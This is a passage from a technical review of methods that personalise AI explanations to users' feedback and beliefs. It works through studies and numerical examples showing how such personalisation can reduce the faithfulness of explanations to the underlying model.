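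Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. If plausible text made people follow advice, the group with explanations should have switched more often. That group also doubted more that the AI could pick the next winner. Yet its median score on a trust questionnaire was higher, at −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. The explanations therefore slightly reduced trust as measured by behaviour, but increased it as measured by the questionnaire.

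None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any AI output (70% correct compared with 63%), so its members may have had less reason to change their answers. The experiment included no faithful explanations, so it cannot show whether people can distinguish them from unfaithful ones. It does illustrate how people's ratings can conflict with their behaviour.

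Participants knew that the AI had supposedly learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics, so they could have questioned the explanations that mentioned the singer's delivery. None commented on this, but one noticed that the explanations contradicted one another. This suggests that some users can spot inconsistencies, a clue to unfaithfulness, without knowing how a model works.

Users can also correct an explanation directly. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether the order in which people see errors affects such corrections. An earlier study had found that people who saw a system's errors first came to mistrust it, while those who saw its successes first relied on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box around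 the region that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The proportion of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the second experiment, the proportion changed between two sessions, and participants believed developers had updated the model in between.

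Pesenti and colleagues found that order had a small effect on how closely participants agreed with the boxes, and only within a session. It had small, inconsistent effects on the accuracy of their corrections, which was generally satisfactory. Order did not affect how accurate or trustworthy participants said the model was.

The accuracy of the participants' corrections is encouraging for systems that use corrections to improve a model. But the classifier did not exist, so the boxes did not describe any computation. Participants compared the boxes with the photograph, and their corrections would have been just as good if a real classifier had detected faces from the background. Accurate corrections can therefore show a developer which parts of an image a model should use without showing which parts it actually used.

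### Mistakes as feedback

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adapts explanations to both what users like and how their decisions turn out. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an agent recommended a direction and justified it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Explanations for the wrong ones mentioned an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, which participants had learned to treat as a warning.

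In an initial study, 30 participants ranked sentences highest and decision trees lowest among explanation formats. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images, but made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees. Participants did not perform especially well with the formats they preferred.

The adaptive system, which Silva and colleagues tested in a second study of 60 people, chose a format at each junction. It recorded how often the participant had asked not to see each format again and how often they had taken a wrong turn with it. It converted each record into a set of probabilities and combined the two:

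chance of a format = λ × (chance based on preferences) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on mistakes)

A neural network set λ, the weight given to the participant's preferences, by predicting which direction the participant would choose. Suppose a driver dislikes decision trees but makes few mistakes with them, so that trees would have a 10% chance of being shown based on her preferences alone and a 60% chance based on her mistakes alone. If the network is 80% sure that she will choose the correct direction, λ is 0.8, and the chance of a tree is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. If it is 80% sure that she will choose a particular wrong direction, λ is 0.2 and the chance rises to 0.50. The system gives her preferences more weight when she seems likely to get the answer right anyway.

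A version that followed only preferences received more positive feedback during the drive than the balanced system, but its users accepted more wrong advice, took longer routes, and appeared less satisfied afterwards with how well it had suited their preferences. Feedback on another version, which considered only mistakes, did not differ significantly from feedback on the balanced system. Feedback during the drive was thus a poor guide to performance, and perhaps even to users' later satisfaction.

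Counting mistakes requires knowing the correct answer. The best route was known in the simulator, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Silva and colleagues also adapted only the format of the explanations and did not measure faithfulness. The agent planned its routes with a standard search algorithm, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The explanations reduced mistakes because certain words coincided with bad advice, not because they described the search. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights helped users in the same way.

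Mistakes can also increase when the explanations come from a real model. In the other experiment by Bauer and colleagues, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers after seeing ten characteristics of each borrower, such as patience and whether the borrower had older siblings. Some participants also saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and others saw the prediction with a LIME explanation. Participants who saw the explanation made the more profitable choice in 57.5% of cases, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only the prediction.

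The explanations showed that high competitiveness counted against a borrower. Participants already believed this and gave it too much weight. When the AI predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. A developer who looked only at mistakes might remove competitiveness from the explanation. That could improve decisions, but it would hide an influence on the model's predictions.

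### Predicting the model's decisions

Asking users to predict what the model will do tests more directly what an explanation has taught them about it. Baer (2026) and three co-authors showed 200 people explanations of an AI's decisions about time series (sequences of measurements over time). They made the explanations 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked participants to predict the AI's decisions. Participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Their predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, so their performance was informative about faithfulness. But the study did not find a drop at every level, so a small loss of faithfulness could go unnoticed.

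The loan officer asked for the swap of postcode and income, so her ratings, her agreement with the model and her corrections would probably not reveal it. Her predictions could reveal it, but only if the bank chose the right cases.

Suppose one applicant's postcode risk is one unit above average, another's income shortfall is one unit above average, and both are otherwise average. The bank's model gives the first a refusal score of 0.40 and the second 0.15. The officer would correctly expect the first applicant to be closer to refusal if she relied on the original explanation, but would choose the second if she relied on the swapped one. Either explanation would give her the right answer if she instead compared an average applicant with one who was a unit above average on both features. Because the two features are correlated, a random sample of applications would contain few cases that separated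 them, so the bank would have to look for such cases deliberately.

An officer may predict the model's behaviour wrongly even when the explanation is faithful, because she misunderstands it or relies on her own beliefs instead. She may also predict correctly without using the explanation, if her beliefs happen to match the model's behaviour. To reduce these problems, the bank could randomly assign some officers explanations from before a round of adaptation and others explanations from after it, then ask both groups to predict the model's behaviour for the same new applicants. If the second group predicted less accurately, the bank would have reason to suspect that adaptation had removed or distorted something useful. More accurate predictions would not prove that faithfulness had increased, because people may make better use of a short approximation than of a long and accurate explanation.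 The bank would still need to test both versions against the model itself.

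## Moving an explanation towards the user's beliefs

When a loan officer rejects a feature attribution, the software doesn't have to replace it with the version she would have written. It can move part of the way. Let w be the model's weights and b the weights the user believes the model has, or thinks it ought to have. The linear blend of the two is

e = (1 − α)w + αb

where α, between 0 and 1, is the user's share. At α = 0 the explanation describes the model, and at α = 1 it describes the user. Yang and colleagues varied this share in their experiment.

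Suppose a second lender's model gives a weight of 0.6 to missed payments, 0.3 to debts and 0.1 to low income. Its loan officer believes the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.25, the blend is (0.475, 0.300, 0.225). Subtracting w from both sides of the formula gives its error:

e − w = α(b − w)

If the tester's perturbations vary the features independently by one unit, infidelity is the squared length of this error, α²‖b − w‖². Here ‖b − w‖² is 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the infidelity is 0.0625 × 0.5, or about 0.031. Small concessions add little infidelity because α is squared. A share of 10% gives an infidelity of only 0.005, compared with 0.125 for a share of 50%.

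The blend works only for explanations made of numbers. It also requires a number from the user for every feature, which few users could supply.

### A cost for unfamiliar explanations

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, propose a framework that covers explanations of any type and can ask much less of the user. The software searches for the explanation e with the lowest cost:

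cost(e) = penalty(e) + λ × incompatibility(e, E)

The penalty measures how poor e is as an explanation of the model, by a standard suited to the type of explanation. E is the user's knowledge, which can be as simple as a list of features she understands. Incompatibility measures how far e departs from E. The weight λ is non-negative, and a higher value gives more weight to compatibility with the user's knowledge.

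The linear blend is the special case in which the penalty is ‖e − w‖² and the incompatibility is ‖e − b‖². The cost is then lowest at e = (w + λb) ÷ (1 + λ), which is the blend with α = λ ÷ (1 + λ). For example, λ = 1/3 gives α = 0.25.

Because the two terms are added, a large enough gain in compatibility can compensate for any increase in the penalty. Jeyasothy and colleagues mention other ways to combine them. Minimising the larger of the two, for example, would prevent a good result on one from making up for a bad result on the other.

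Developers also have to decide what counts as compatible with a user's knowledge. Jeyasothy (2024), in *Génération d'explications post-hoc personnalisées*, gives the example of a classifier that identifies a carrot. One explanation cites its orange colour and sweet taste, and another cites its high levels of provitamin A and sucrose. A layperson and an expert both list colour and taste as what they know. The layperson wants an explanation in those terms, but the expert already understands their role and may want to learn something else. Although both users list the same features, incompatibility counts the unfamiliar features in an explanation for the layperson and the familiar ones for the expert. Software that assumes every user wants familiar terms will therefore give the expert nothing new.

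### Counterfactuals that still change the decision

Jeyasothy and colleagues first applied the framework to counterfactuals, in a method called KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation). Their example is a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might involve lowering his blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eating 50 g more carbohydrate. If he understands only exercise and weight, KICE would look for a counterfactual in those terms, such as running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg.

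Here e is an altered version of the input x, and its cost is

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ × (the part of ‖x − e‖² due to unfamiliar features)

A change to an unfamiliar feature therefore costs 1 + λ times as much as an equal change to a familiar one. KICE considers only inputs for which the model gives a different prediction. It finds one as follows:

1. It samples points at random from a small ellipse around x. The ellipse is narrower along unfamiliar features, by a factor of √(1 + λ), so all points on its edge have the same cost.
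2. It runs the model on each point.
3. If no prediction changes, it samples from a thin layer just outside the ellipse, and keeps adding layers until a prediction changes.

The method needs no access to the model's internals. Its answer is approximate because the samples may miss a slightly cheaper point.

The bank's model from the earlier sections shows what λ does. The applicant's refusal score is 0.50. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a score of 0.35 or less, and the loan officer accepts only income as a reason. The exact solutions are:

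| Counterfactual | Change in postcode risk | Change in income shortfall | Change in years in job | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest (λ = 0) | −0.32 | −0.12 | +0.04 | 0.12 |
| λ = 4 | −0.22 | −0.41 | +0.03 | 0.22 |
| Income only | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each set of changes would bring the score down to 0.35, so all three counterfactuals are true. The officer's preferred counterfactual is farther from the applicant's current situation, so she has to change more. The income-only version requires her to make up about eight times as much of her income shortfall as the nearest one does. She may also wrongly conclude that the model relies mainly on income, although the counterfactual doesn't include that claim.

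Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on an artificial two-feature dataset called half-moons, on Boston house prices and on breast cancer records. They compared it with the nearest counterfactual and with a counterfactual that could change only familiar features. The table gives the average squared distance, with the part due to unfamiliar features in brackets.

| Dataset | Nearest | KICE | Familiar features only |
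|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.48 (0) |
| Boston | 1.48 (0.70) | 1.72 (0.13) | 2.26 (0) |
| Breast cancer | 8.82 (7.27) | 10.74 (1.25) | 22.42 (0) |

On the Boston and breast cancer data, KICE removed more than 80% of the unfamiliar change while increasing squared distance by 16% to 22%. These averages exclude the cases where no counterfactual could be reached by changing only the familiar features, which were 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast cancer cases. KICE can still find a counterfactual in such cases because it penalizes unfamiliar changes without forbidding them.

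All the users were simulated. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small decision tree and treated the features it used as the user's knowledge, so the simulated users knew features that helped to predict the outcome. A real user might know only features the model ignores, and KICE would then have to rely on unfamiliar ones.

λ is also hard to choose because its effect can be gradual or abrupt. Jeyasothy tried eleven evenly spaced values between 0 and 3 on two half-moons cases. In one, the counterfactual moved gradually as λ rose. In the other, it barely moved up to 1.2, then jumped to a different part of the data at 1.5 because the model's decision boundary curved the other way. A small adjustment after a user's complaint can therefore replace the explanation entirely, although the new counterfactual is still true.

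### Surrogates that give up fidelity

A surrogate has no such protection. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*, applied the same cost to linear surrogates in a method called KISM (Knowledge Integration in Surrogate Model). KISM works like LIME, but adds a charge for giving weight to unfamiliar features:

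cost(e) = fidelity error + a small charge for large weights + λ × (sum of squared weights on unfamiliar features)

The fidelity error is the sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the model's on the altered copies of the input. KICE excludes any candidate that misstates the model's prediction, whereas KISM allows any linear formula, and λ determines how much fidelity is given up. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019) had warned that explanations relying mainly on features relevant to the user might be easy to interpret but low in fidelity.

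Jeyasothy's thesis measures how much fidelity is lost. For one Californian house, the simulated user understood location and the numbers of rooms and bedrooms. The penalty, which is almost entirely fidelity error, was 378 for LIME and 10% higher, at 417, for KISM. A surrogate restricted to the user's features had a penalty of 480, 27% higher than LIME's. Averaged over the test cases, KISM's penalty was 3% higher than LIME's on the half-moons data and 7% higher on the Boston data. But in the Boston explanations, KISM also raised the one feature the simulated user knew from an average rank of 6.1 to 4.5.

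These losses look modest, but one reason for caution is that KISM is meant to exploit correlations. For example, vegetables with a lot of provitamin A tend to be orange, so Jeyasothy treats an explanation based on colour as equivalent to one based on provitamin A.

The bank's model is an example of how misleading this can be. We leave out years in job, so the true weights are 0.40 for postcode and 0.15 for income, and we treat income as the only familiar feature. We also set λ equal to the number of altered copies, ignore the small penalty for large weights, and scale the copies so that each feature has an average square of 1.

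If postcode and income vary independently in the copies, the penalty halves the weight on postcode to 0.20 and leaves income at 0.15, with an average squared error of 0.04. If their correlation is 0.9, the weight on postcode falls to 0.06 and the weight on income rises to 0.45, with an average squared error of 0.02. The second surrogate misdescribes the model far more, but its measured error is half as large because moving weight between correlated features barely changes the predictions, as with the officer's swap. Its error would be about 0.20 on copies in which the features vary independently, so developers who fit a personalised surrogate to correlated copies need to test it on a different set.

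Jeyasothy recommends measuring personalisation and explanation quality separately. Jeyasothy also suggests that when the model conflicts with the user's knowledge, the system could help the user learn about the unfamiliar features instead of avoiding them.

### Rules in the user's vocabulary

Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025), in *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences*, build a user's preferences into if-then rules. Their method, CoRIfEE-Pref, starts with conditions from a few trees of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It also uses a graph of concepts in which, for example, a PhD falls under higher education. Each user has a weight between 0 and 1 for each concept.

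The method combines conditions into longer rules and keeps a rule only if this product reaches a set threshold:

rule quality × user preference

Rule quality measures how well a rule separates the classes in the data. User preference is the average weight of the rule's conditions, where each condition gets the highest weight the user has given to its value or to a broader concept that includes it. In the paper's example, a general user gives higher education a weight of 0.90 and overtime 0.85, so a rule about PhD holders who work more than 65 hours has a preference of 0.875. The score is quality multiplied by preference, so a less accurate rule can score higher. A rule with a quality of 0.75 and a preference of 0.80 scores 0.60, while one with a quality of 0.90 and a preference of 0.50 scores 0.45.

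Mahya and Fürnkranz tested the method with two simulated users on five datasets. Preference scores rose in every case, for instance from 0.185 to 0.555 for one user on bank marketing data, while accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. However, ChatGPT supplied the users' weights. The method selected rules using these weights, and the preference score was calculated from the same weights. The increase was therefore to be expected and does not show that real people would find the rules clearer.

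The small loss of accuracy also does not measure fidelity, because accuracy compares the rules with the correct answers in the data, whereas fidelity compares them with the model. On the heart disease data, the original rules were 87.4% accurate and one user's rules were 86.8% accurate. The two sets could disagree about as few as 0.6% of patients, or as many as 25.8% if they made their mistakes on different patients. The study does not report how often they actually disagreed.

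The wording of the rules gives some reason for concern. One original rule predicted a high income for husbands with a master's degree who work as executive managers for at least 59.8 hours a week. The version for a user who prefers broad concepts covers spouses with higher education who work overtime in managerial jobs. This includes wives, whom the original rule did not cover. If the forest treats husbands and wives differently, the broader rule is partly false.

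### How the loss grows over rounds

So far, each explanation has changed only once. Suppose the second lender's officer keeps objecting, and the software responds each time by blending the latest explanation with her beliefs:

eₜ = (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ + αb, starting from e₀ = w

Subtracting b from both sides gives eₜ − b = (1 − α)(eₜ₋₁ − b). Each round therefore shrinks the remaining gap to the user's beliefs by a factor of 1 − α. After t rounds the gap is (1 − α)ᵗ(w − b), and the explanation's error is

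eₜ − w = [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ](b − w)

The term in square brackets is the fraction of the distance from the model to the user's beliefs that the explanation has moved. The infidelity is the square of this fraction multiplied by ‖b − w‖² = 0.5. The table's last column shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well the explanation's ranking agrees with the officer's.

| Round | Missed payments | Debts | Low income | Distance covered | Infidelity | Tau |
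|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 25% | 0.031 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 44% | 0.096 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.300 | 0.389 | 58% | 0.167 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.258 | 0.300 | 0.442 | 68% | 0.234 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 100% | 0.500 | 1 |

Round 1 makes the explanation less faithful but no closer to her ranking, which gives her a reason to object again. In round 3, low income overtakes missed payments as the largest influence in the explanation. By round 4, the explanation matches her ranking exactly, although the model has not changed.

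A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss this drift. The squared changes between consecutive versions in the first three rounds are 0.031, 0.018 and 0.010, so the explanation appears to stabilise while its distance from the model keeps growing.

The software can avoid the drift by going back to the model in every round and minimising ‖e − w‖² + λ‖e − b‖². With λ = 1/3, it produces (0.475, 0.300, 0.225) each time, and infidelity stays at 0.031. The officer would then see the same explanation after every complaint, so a developer might be tempted to raise λ after each rejection. Doubling λ each time gives infidelities of 0.031, 0.080 and 0.163, almost as bad as editing the previous explanation. Setting λ to (4/3)ᵗ − 1 in round t reproduces the table exactly.

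Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, note that users' needs can determine whether the search treats a property such as fidelity as a penalty or a constraint. A constraint would solve the lender's problem. If infidelity must not exceed 0.05, the user's share cannot exceed √(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or about 32%, regardless of λ or the number of rounds.

Raising λ does a different kind of harm in KICE. In the first bank's example, the counterfactual would move towards the income-only version, and its squared distance would rise from 0.12 towards 1.00. The advice to the applicant would remain true but become more and more demanding.

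### When the user is right about the model

All of this assumes that the first explanation was faithful. If it wasn't, and the user understands the model correctly, the same blending can make the explanation more faithful. Suppose the second lender's software fitted its surrogate to too few altered copies and produced (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which makes low income the largest influence. The model's true weights are still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the infidelity is 0.32. A different loan officer has seen hundreds of the model's decisions and correctly worked out that missed payments matter most. If her beliefs match the true weights, each blend with α = 0.25 multiplies the infidelity by 0.75², so it falls to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.06 over three rounds.

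Her beliefs can be partly wrong and still improve the explanation. If her weights are closer to the model's than the first explanation's are, every blend of the two is also closer than the first explanation. But further rounds can overshoot. Suppose she believes the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0), which slightly exaggerates the role of missed payments. The blend matches the model exactly when it is 80% of the way to her view. With α = 0.25, it comes closest in round six, and then its infidelity rises towards 0.02, the error in her own beliefs. Her satisfaction would keep rising after round six, so only a test against the model could show when to stop.

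An infidelity test does not require the true weights, so the software can run one on both the original explanation and the officer's corrected version, and accept the correction only if it does better. This treats the officer's complaint as a hypothesis about the model, and insisting on it does not make the software more likely to accept it.

Users' knowledge of the data can also improve an explanation. Jeyasothy gives the example of a counterfactual that calls for a house in Paris with the postcode 94000, but no such house exists because Paris postcodes begin with 75. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* describes using experts' knowledge to generate more sensible altered inputs around the case being explained. This changes which inputs the software tests the model on, but the model still determines the answers.

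Poyiadzi and colleagues show that a surrogate covering a smaller region can balance fidelity and simplicity better, and they report experiments in which making the procedure interactive led to better explanations. If an officer objects that an explanation doesn't fit applicants like this one, the software could fit a new surrogate to closer cases. Her feedback would then determine which cases the surrogate covers, but her beliefs about how the model treats those cases would not affect the explanation.

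## Letting users choose what they are shown

Instead of moving an explanation towards a user's beliefs, software can prepare several explanations, leave them unaltered and let her feedback decide which one she sees. A typical system works as follows:

1. It generates a candidate set for the decision.
2. It scores each candidate on properties such as fidelity and length.
3. It discards candidates that fail a test on those scores.
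4. It asks the user to rank or compare a few of the rest.
5. It fits a model of her preferences to her answers.
6. It uses that model to rank every remaining candidate and shows her the best.

If the user is dissatisfied, steps 4 to 6 repeat. The explanations cannot drift over rounds, because her feedback never changes their content. But her feedback can still lead to the least faithful candidate, so the faithfulness of the explanation she sees depends heavily on which candidates the first three steps let through.

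### Rules as candidates

The candidate explanations in *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) are if-then rules about a neural network. The method builds all the rules before it asks the user anything, whereas in *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences*, preferences affect which rules the software builds. *PREF-XAI* first replaces the correct answers in the network's training data with the network's own predictions, so that the rules describe the network. It then divides each numerical feature into three or four intervals and searches for combinations of feature values that occur reasonably often and lead to the same prediction.

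The software explains a case by selecting the rules whose conditions the case meets and whose conclusion matches the network's prediction. These requirements alone would admit some very poor rules. For example, "Refuse anyone who earns less than £1 million" fits almost any refused applicant but is wrong about everyone the bank approved. Greco and colleagues exclude such rules by setting a minimum confidence. A rule's confidence is the share of training cases meeting its conditions for which the network made the prediction the rule states. They set the minimum at 1.0, so a single exception disqualifies a rule.

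Greco and colleagues write that this guarantees perfect fidelity, but it does so only for the training cases. The second lender from the previous section shows the difference. Its model gives a weight of 0.6 to missed payments, 0.3 to high debts and 0.1 to low income. Suppose each factor is either present or absent, and the model refuses anyone who scores at least 0.65. An applicant with all three factors scores 1.0, and three rules might explain her refusal:

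| Refuse applicants with | Lowest possible score | Always true of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debts | 0.9 | Yes |
| Missed payments and low income | 0.7 | Yes |
| High debts and low income | 0.4 | No |

If every past applicant with high debts and a low income had also missed payments, the third rule would have a confidence of 1.0, like the others. But the model would still approve someone with high debts and a low income who had always paid on time.

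A rule can also have no exceptions in the training data by chance. Suppose 40 past applicants met a rule's conditions and the model refused all of them. Even if they were a random sample of such applicants, the rule could still be wrong for 7% of them in general, because a rule with that error rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no exceptions in 40 cases. A search through many rules can find many that show no exceptions by chance. Of 1,000 rules that each cover 40 training cases and are wrong 5% of the time, about 130 would show none. The evaluation in *PREF-XAI* does not test the rules on new cases. A developer could easily do so by inventing applicants who meet a rule's conditions, varying their other features and running the network on them.

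For models made of decision trees, software can prove that a rule has no exceptions by finding a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other features. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) describes a method that can list every sufficient reason and encode users' preferences among them. A small decision tree could reproduce the second lender's decisions, and the list for this applicant would contain only the first two rules in the table.

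*Preferences*, a documentation page for the PyXAI library, which explains tree-based models, describes how users can assign each feature a penalty or exclude it. One option sets the penalties by how common the words in a feature's name are, so renaming a column could change the explanation. If the loan officer excluded missed payments, no sufficient reason would remain, and PyXAI would return an empty result, which would be frustrating for her but accurate. She could still ask for a counterfactual, since the model would have approved the applicant with both lower debts and a higher income.

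### Learning from a ranking

In PREF-XAI, the user ranks a few of the rules that cover the case, and the software looks for a utility function that reproduces her ranking:

utility = sum of the weights of the features in the rule + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × (number of conditions ÷ maximum possible)

Support is the share of all training cases that meet the rule's conditions and receive its prediction. Confirmation measures how much more common the conditions are among cases with that prediction than among the rest. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Confidence does not appear in the formula because every candidate has a confidence of 1.0, so a user cannot give up confidence to get a shorter rule or one with a favourite feature. She also cannot give a negative weight to a feature she dislikes seeing.

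Suppose the second lender's officer, who thinks low income matters most, ranks "high debts and low income" first, "missed payments and low income" second and "missed payments and high debts" last. The rules are equally long, and for simplicity we can ignore support and confirmation. If m, d and i are the weights on missed payments, debts and income, her ranking implies that

d + i > m + i, so d > m

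m + i > m + d, so i > d

Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, and Greco and colleagues compare two main ways of choosing one. The first is a linear programme that finds the weights with the largest margin ε, where each rule must score at least ε more than the next one in her ranking. Here the constraints are d − m ≥ ε and i − d ≥ ε, and the solution is m = 0, d = 1/3 and i = 2/3, with a margin of 1/3.

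The second method samples 10,000 sets of weights from all those that reproduce her ranking and averages them. It uses the hit-and-run algorithm, which starts from one acceptable set, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the acceptable region, and repeats. In this example the region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), in the order m, d, i. The average is about (0.11, 0.28, 0.61), almost the reverse of the model's weights.

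Both methods rank "high debts and low income" first. They have learned the officer's preferences correctly, but the rule she prefers is the one that doesn't always hold for the model, and it leaves out the factor that influences the model most.

The learned weights are most useful for rules the user hasn't seen. In the paper's worked example, a network classifies a breast tissue sample as benign, and a simulated user ranks ten of the fifteen rules listed. The software then ranks all fifteen. It puts a rule first that the user had not ranked, and the same rule comes first in the user's true ranking. The two full rankings disagree on only three of 105 pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.94. (The paper prints 0.41, which does not fit its own rankings.)

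The weights were less accurate. The simulated user had a weight of 0.114 for support and 0.003 for confirmation, but the software inferred 0 and 0.180. Greco and colleagues explain that the two measures often correlate. With a minimum confidence of 1.0, they are proportional for any one prediction, because no case with a different prediction meets a rule's conditions. Ranking the rules for a single case therefore cannot reveal which measure the user cares about. A utility function is a kind of surrogate for the user, so it can predict her choices even when its weights don't reflect her reasons.

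The main experiments used data on customers leaving a bank, customers leaving a telephone company, and applications for credit secured on a home. On all three datasets, the learned rankings correlated positively with those of simulated users, and the top five rules overlapped substantially. Sampling reproduced preferences slightly better overall than the linear programme, but the linear programme placed more new rules above the user's highest-ranked one, averaging 1.66 against 1.28 for the bank, 5.37 against 4.60 for the telephone company, and 3.54 against 3.01 for credit. Greco and colleagues count these new rules as discoveries, but some are rules the user would not have preferred. They suggest asking people to rank between 7 and 12 rules, because longer rankings improve accuracy but take more effort.

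The simulated users had preferences of exactly the form the method assumes. Real people may give contradictory rankings or have preferences that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, an officer might want a rule to mention debts only if it also mentions income. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) allows such conditional preferences for counterfactuals and semifactuals. Semifactuals describe changes that would not have altered the decision ("even if you had earned £5,000 more, the bank would have refused").

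### Filtering and pairwise choices

*AlignXAI*, a 2026 student poster by Amare at the University of Tartu, describes software that generates 18 candidate explanations for each decision. Nine come from LIME with different settings, and three each come from SHAP, a causal version of SHAP, and integrated gradients, which measures a feature's influence by gradually changing a neutral input into the actual one. The software scores the candidates on properties including correctness (fidelity), stability and compactness.

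It then applies a Pareto filter, which discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This can preserve an explanation of low fidelity simply because it is short. Suppose four candidates differ only in fidelity and length, and compactness is 1 minus a tenth of the number of features:

| Candidate | Fidelity | Features | Result of the filter | Utility with equal weights | Utility with 60% on compactness |
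|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 10 | Kept | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.90 | 5 | Kept | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.85 | 6 | Discarded | – | – |
| D | 0.40 | 1 | Kept | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The filter discards C, which is fairly faithful, because B is both shorter and more faithful. D survives because nothing else is as short, and a user who puts 60% of the weight on compactness will receive it. A fidelity threshold of 0.85 would have removed D before the user could choose it.

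A Pareto filter also removes fewer candidates as scores are added, because each added score gives a candidate another chance to excel. If the scores were unrelated, about 7 of 18 candidates would remain on average with three scores, and about 15 with six.

To learn preferences, AlignXAI presents candidates in pairs. Its simulated users each have a weight for every score, and their choices are noisy:

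chance of choosing e₁ over e₂ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(U(e₁) − U(e₂)) ÷ τ))

U is a candidate's utility, and a larger τ makes choices more random. With τ = 0.1, the user who prefers compactness would choose D over B about 60% of the time. RankSVM, a ranking algorithm, then looks for weights that give the chosen candidate in each pair the higher score.

Amare compares AlignXAI with AutoXAI, which relies on stated priorities. When AlignXAI used all the scores, the rank correlation with users' true preferences for the top three explanations was between 0.45 and 0.86, compared with 0 to 0.43 for AutoXAI. With only three scores, AlignXAI's correlation was between 0 and 0.38 on bank marketing data, and AutoXAI's was slightly higher for one of the four models. A version trained on random choices had correlations as low as −0.64, although random feedback would normally give values near 0. The figures are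 therefore more useful for comparing systems than as absolute measures of agreement.

Most of the improvement came within the first 10 to 20 comparisons for each training case, so a person who compared explanations for 50 decisions would have to make 500 to 1,000 choices.

The simulation also gives users access to the candidates' fidelity scores, which affect each choice. A real loan officer can see that an explanation is short but not that it is faithful. Software could display the scores, but the experts in the study by Han and colleagues largely disregarded them. If the officer cannot see fidelity or does not care about it, the software will learn from her choices to give it little weight.

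### Showing part of one explanation

Users can also select from the contents of a single explanation. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, used LIME to find the ten words that most influenced a classifier's judgement of a film review as positive or negative. Their software greyed out the words it expected people to consider irrelevant to that judgement and left the rest highlighted. It learned what people considered relevant from their feedback on ten other reviews.

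In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews with help from the classifier, which was wrong about half of them. One group saw every word highlighted, while the other two gave feedback and saw explanations based on it. The selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on over-reliance, which is how often people agreed with the classifier when it was wrong. Participants who had given feedback rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, but found the task more mentally demanding.

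People who judged words the software had already highlighted marked an average of 52 different words as relevant, while those who picked out words themselves supplied only 11, and their most common choices were all positive or neutral. With this limited feedback, the software often greyed out "best" and "like", which are plainly relevant to whether a review is positive.

Lai and colleagues found that most mistakes in the first study came from two of the 20 reviews. In a second study of 161 people, they showed half of the participants the same 20 reviews and the other half randomly chosen ones. The software relied on the majority view of first-study participants who had judged highlighted words, rather than on new feedback. With random reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. With the original 20, selective explanations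 again made no significant difference.

The improvement probably came from highlighting better evidence about the review. One reviewer praised the singer Deanna Durbin, but the classifier labelled the review negative, partly because of words such as "this" and "to". Greying out these words made the bad evidence less prominent. Across the random reviews that the classifier got wrong, the share of highlighted words supporting the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%.

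The words that stay highlighted can misrepresent the classifier. Suppose six words made it call a review negative and four others counted as positive. If the software greys out three of the six, the highlighted words will include four that support a positive verdict and only three that support the negative one the classifier gave. Participants in the second study still felt that they understood the AI better with selective explanations, but the study did not test whether they understood it better.

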